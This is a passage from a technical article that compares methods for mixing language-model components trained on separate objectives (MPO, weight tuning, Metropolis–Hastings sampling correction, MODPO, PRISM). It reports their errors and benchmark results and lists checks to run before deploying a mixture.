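| 0.1 | Parameter merging, equal weights | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
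| 0.1 | Max-min reinforcement learning | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| 0.5 | Parameter merging, equal weights | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | Max-min reinforcement learning | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |

MPO is designed to maximize the minimum score across objectives, and it has the highest minimum of the three methods at both strengths. But the reference checkpoint would score 50% against itself on every objective, so at β = 0.1 its minimum is higher than that of all three methods. MPO improves on the reference for every objective only at β = 0.5.

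At β = 0.1, the search gave the humor model a weight near zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmlessness model's already high humor reward, but the GPT judges preferred the reference's humor to the harmlessness model's in more than half of the decided comparisons. Either way, the near-zero weight means only that the mixture is already close enough to the humor model.

A developer with reliable reward scores can instead try several sets of weights, score the responses that each mixture generates, and keep the best-scoring weights, which can exclude a bad component. In the Theorem 7 example at η = 0.01, MPO would weight the components equally by symmetry, and the mixture would lose 9.7β. Tuning the weights against the true objective would put all the weight on one component and lose only 0.75β.

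But tuning can't correct each response's error separately, because it adjusts only one number per component. With the 4 : 1 : 1 component above, the best weights reduce the loss on the equally weighted objective from 0.034β to 0.029β. No weights between 0 and 1 give C more than 3/8, but it should have 3/7. The tuning score should also include the KL penalty to guard against reward hacking.

### Sampling the mixture more accurately

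To reduce the error from decoding one token at a time, Kurennoy and colleagues study a correction called independence Metropolis–Hastings, which works as follows:

1. Generate M responses independently with the token-by-token decoder. At each token, record z, the sum of the weighted products over the vocabulary before rescaling. Multiply the z values along each response to get its weight, ρ.
2. Hold the first response.
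3. Take the remaining responses in order. Replace the held response with the new one if the new ρ is higher, and otherwise with probability ρ_new/ρ_held.
4. Return the response held at the end.

The value of z is 1 when the components agree on the next token and falls as they disagree more, so ρ is low for responses on which they often disagreed. The true mixture is proportional to the decoder's probability times ρ, so accepting responses at these rates moves the output toward it. The software has to compute z from each component's normalized probabilities, because averaging raw logits gives the right next-token distribution but the wrong z.

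In their two-token example, the decoder chooses one opening with probability 5/8 instead of 1/2. The components disagree after that opening, and ρ is 0.6. After the other opening, ρ is 1. With two responses, the Metropolis–Hastings correction lowers 5/8 to 17/32, or about 0.53. A simpler method, picking one of the two responses in proportion to ρ, lowers it only to about 0.57. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that Metropolis–Hastings is never farther from the mixture than this simpler method, for any number of responses. Always picking the response with the highest ρ is riskier, because in some of their tests it was farther from the mixture than no correction.

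They measured the error exactly on artificial policies with a four-token vocabulary, where a computer can list every response. These are average KL divergences from the mixture in three of their five settings:

| Setting | 1 response (no correction) | 2 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 6 tokens | 0.154 | 0.022 | below 0.0001 |
| More concentrated policies, 6 tokens | 0.603 | 0.181 | 0.0089 |
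| Longer responses, 10 tokens | 0.270 | 0.060 | 0.0008 |

In all five settings, the first update removed 70% to 95% of the error. These policies are exact optima by construction, so the mixture is also the ideal policy and every reduction in error is a real improvement.

Long responses are much harder to correct, because a selection rule can only return a response that the decoder generated. Kurennoy and colleagues show that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with response length. If a 1,000-token response consists of independent repetitions of their two-token example, their formula implies that even with about ten million samples, the total variation distance between the output and the mixture would be about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

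The correction was also tested on adapters for Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model from 2026, all trained with DPO at β = 0.1. One pair specialized in accuracy and brevity on GSM8K, and another in helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an assistant. Each test used 1,319 prompts and up to 17 responses at a time.

Nobody can compute the exact mixture for full responses, so Kurennoy and colleagues used a lower bound on how much closer the correction brings the output to it. The bound compares the logarithm of the average ρ with the average logarithm of ρ. On GSM8K the output moved at least 0.74 to 1.64 nats closer on average, depending on the weights. On HH-RLHF the bounds were 0.06 to 0.28 nats.

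These are the GSM8K results with equal weights:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Length of answer (tokens) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token decoding | 88.88 | 292 | 292 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, 3 responses | 90.09 | 272 | 874 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, 17 responses | 90.15 | 264 | 4,956 |
| Majority vote, 3 responses | 90.37 | 289 | 874 |
| Majority vote, 17 responses | 91.31 | 287 | 4,956 |

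The corrected answers were more accurate and shorter, and most of the gain in accuracy came from the first three responses. Generating three responses at once raised the average waiting time by 16–20%. A majority vote on the final answer was even more accurate, but its answers were longer.

On HH-RLHF, using 17 responses raised harmlessness and lowered helpfulness. With a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness, the weighted reward fell from 1.184 to 1.115. The objective could still have improved, because it also includes a KL penalty. If the adapters were exact optima for these rewards, the objective would have risen by at least 0.1 × 0.158, or about 0.016. The divergence from the reference would then have fallen by at least 0.85 nats, enough to offset the lost reward and produce that rise. Measuring the divergence on the generated responses would test whether the adapters are close to optimal.

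The GSM8K adapters may not have reached the optimum of their training objective. A script labeled the brevity pairs by counting tokens, so it always preferred the shorter answer, and DPO has no finite optimum when the labels are unanimous.

### When better sampling makes the output worse

Metropolis–Hastings moves the output toward the mixture of the supplied models, including their mistakes. Kurennoy and colleagues construct an example in which this is harmful at every step. In its smallest version, responses have two tokens and the two components have equal weights. The first token is A or B, and both components choose it evenly. They differ only in the probability that the second token is 1:

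| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal component 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ideal component 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Component 1, as supplied | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Component 2, as supplied | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The ideal components disagree after A, so the ideal policy starts with A only 37.5% of the time. The supplied components disagree after B instead, so their mixture starts with A 62.5% of the time. The token-by-token decoder ignores what comes later and starts with A half the time, which happens to be closer to the ideal. The correction removes this accidental advantage:

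| Responses generated | Probability of A | KL from the supplied mixture | Loss on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.500 | 0.032 | 0.032β |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.001 | 0.103β |
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.0001 | 0.123β |
| Unlimited | 0.625 | 0 | 0.128β |

Full correction quadruples the loss in this example. The components are far from optimal, with a regret of 0.44β each, so the example doesn't show that correction is usually harmful. But if the same components were optimal for another pair of rewards, the decoder would produce the same responses with the same ρ values, and full correction would reduce the loss from 0.032β to zero. The recorded data are therefore not enough to determine whether correction is harmful.

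The lower bound on improvement is positive in both cases, but it doesn't limit how far the output still is from the supplied mixture, since the samples may have missed important responses. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that no statistic computed only from sampled responses and their ρ values can reliably certify that this remaining distance is small.

### Training with several objectives in view

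Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced MODPO, the baseline in Shi and colleagues' safety task. It trains a new model for each set of weights. If the preference pairs are for objective 2, the loss for preferred response y and rejected response y′ is

−log σ((βG − w_1·[r_1(y) − r_1(y′)])/w_2)

where G is the log-ratio gap, as in DPO, and r_1 is the reward function for objective 1. With enough comparisons, the loss is lowest when

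βG = w_1·[r_1(y) − r_1(y′)] + w_2·[R_2(y) − R_2(y′)]

If r_1 is correct, this is the gap that the ideal policy for the weighted reward should have.

The reward r_1 can come from an explicit reward model or from a component's implicit reward, β·log(π_1/π_ref). The implicit reward includes component 1's log error, so the new model has a relative log error of w_1·(b_1(y) − b_1(y′)) on the pair, the same amount that component 1 contributes to the error of a geometric mixture. With the implicit reward, MODPO therefore keeps all of component 1's error and replaces component 2's error with the new training run's error.

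MODPO's result depends on which component supplies the reward. In the example with the flawed 4 : 1 : 1 component, suppose the preference data compare all three responses and training is exact. If the flawed component supplies r_1, MODPO produces (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), the same as mixing. If the accurate component supplies the reward and the preference pairs are for the other objective, MODPO produces the ideal (2, 2, 3)/7. A developer who doesn't know which component is better could use an explicit reward model for one objective instead.

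Like DPO, MODPO can't learn preferences about responses missing from its comparisons. If both datasets compare only A with B, training with equal weights leaves a uniform checkpoint unchanged, so C keeps its probability of 1/3. Mixing the two DPO models gave the same result.

Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or outperformed existing methods on safety and long-form question answering, using about a third as much computation as reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards. But each new set of weights requires its own training run, which takes about as long as ordinary DPO.

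PRISM, from *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), instead trains the components together as parts of a mixture. The components share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects among them. Each reward has its own component, and a negative component is trained to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. The decoder takes a weighted sum of the reward components' logits and subtracts a multiple of the negative component's logits.

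The derivation assumes that every component is the exact optimum for a shared reference and a shared KL strength β. Training only approximates this, because it uses a version of GRPO that clips each update, discards the scale of the rewards, and has no explicit KL penalty in the loss. The reference also changes during training, because the current mixture becomes the reference for the next round. The result is therefore not the exact optimum for the original checkpoint and a fixed β.

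PRISM addresses one weakness of training components separately. It samples training responses from the mixture and scores them with the reward functions. If the components' errors combine to make a vague reply common, that reply, which separate training would rarely sample, appears in the training data and gets a low score.

Liang and colleagues tested this choice with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a tool-use benchmark. When each component generated its own training responses, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 34.6% under one scoring rule and from 53.5% to 52.5% under the other. This supports training on the mixture's own output, but the differences are small, and the components share an underlying model, so they are less independent than models from different developers.

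In the main comparisons, PRISM had the best overall science score for all three base models, though its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.6 to 17.8 points. The competing methods combined the rewards before training, so the results don't show how PRISM compares with mixing separately trained models.

Users can change PRISM's weights without retraining. Liang and colleagues tried three settings, each giving one reward a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25. In each setting, the measure for the favored reward was the highest of the three. Weights far from those used in training could still produce responses that training never covered.

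The methods differ in what they do about component errors and in the work that a new set of weights requires:

| Method | Component errors | Work for new weights |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | Inherits them | None, but a new objective needs a new search |
| Tuning weights on reward scores | Can avoid a bad component | Generate and score samples for each candidate |
| Metropolis–Hastings | Inherits them | None, but every answer needs several responses |
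| MODPO with an implicit reward | Inherits one component's, replaces the other's | One DPO-length run |
| PRISM | Can reduce those that appear in the mixture's output | None, but each token needs one branch per reward plus one |
| Retraining on the weighted reward | Replaces them with the new run's errors | One full training run |

A developer could also train one model to imitate the finished mixture. Decoding would then take less compute, but the new model would copy the mixture's errors along with its strengths.

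### Checks before using a mixture

The first check is to put all the weight on one component and confirm that the decoder reproduces that component's behavior. This would catch the kind of software difference that probably affected the *Swiss-Knife* comparison. The training records should then show whether the components share a reference checkpoint and KL strength, and whether the training program applied the KL penalty correctly.

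The next check is to estimate the mixture's full objective, including the KL penalty, from its own samples, using reward models not used in training. This doesn't require a retrained model for comparison. If the mixture scores lower than a component model or the reference checkpoint, it falls short of the ideal by at least that difference.

It also helps to find and read responses that are much more likely under the mixture than under any component. In the Theorem 7 example, a few samples from the mixture would reveal the vague reply.

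With a trusted reward for every objective, a developer can estimate the mixture's loss directly. For components that share a reference and a β, compute for each sampled response

D(y) = Σ w_i·log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) − R_w(y)/β

D equals the averaged log error b̄ plus a constant. When errors are small, the mixture's loss is about β/2 times the variance of D over several responses to the same prompt. Errors in the reward model also raise this estimate. At β = 0.1, random reward errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would add 1.25 units of reward to it, so the check works best with an automatic score or a very accurate reward model.

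None of these checks uses agreement among the components as evidence of quality. Agreement can be informative when mistakes are independent, as in the majority vote on GSM8K, where correct answers coincide and wrong ones can scatter over many values. But component models often share a reference checkpoint, and may share training data or reward models, so they can easily make the same mistake. They also agree about text whose probabilities neither training run changed from the reference's. Such text has a high ρ, and Metropolis–Hastings favors it, even if neither component learned anything about its quality.
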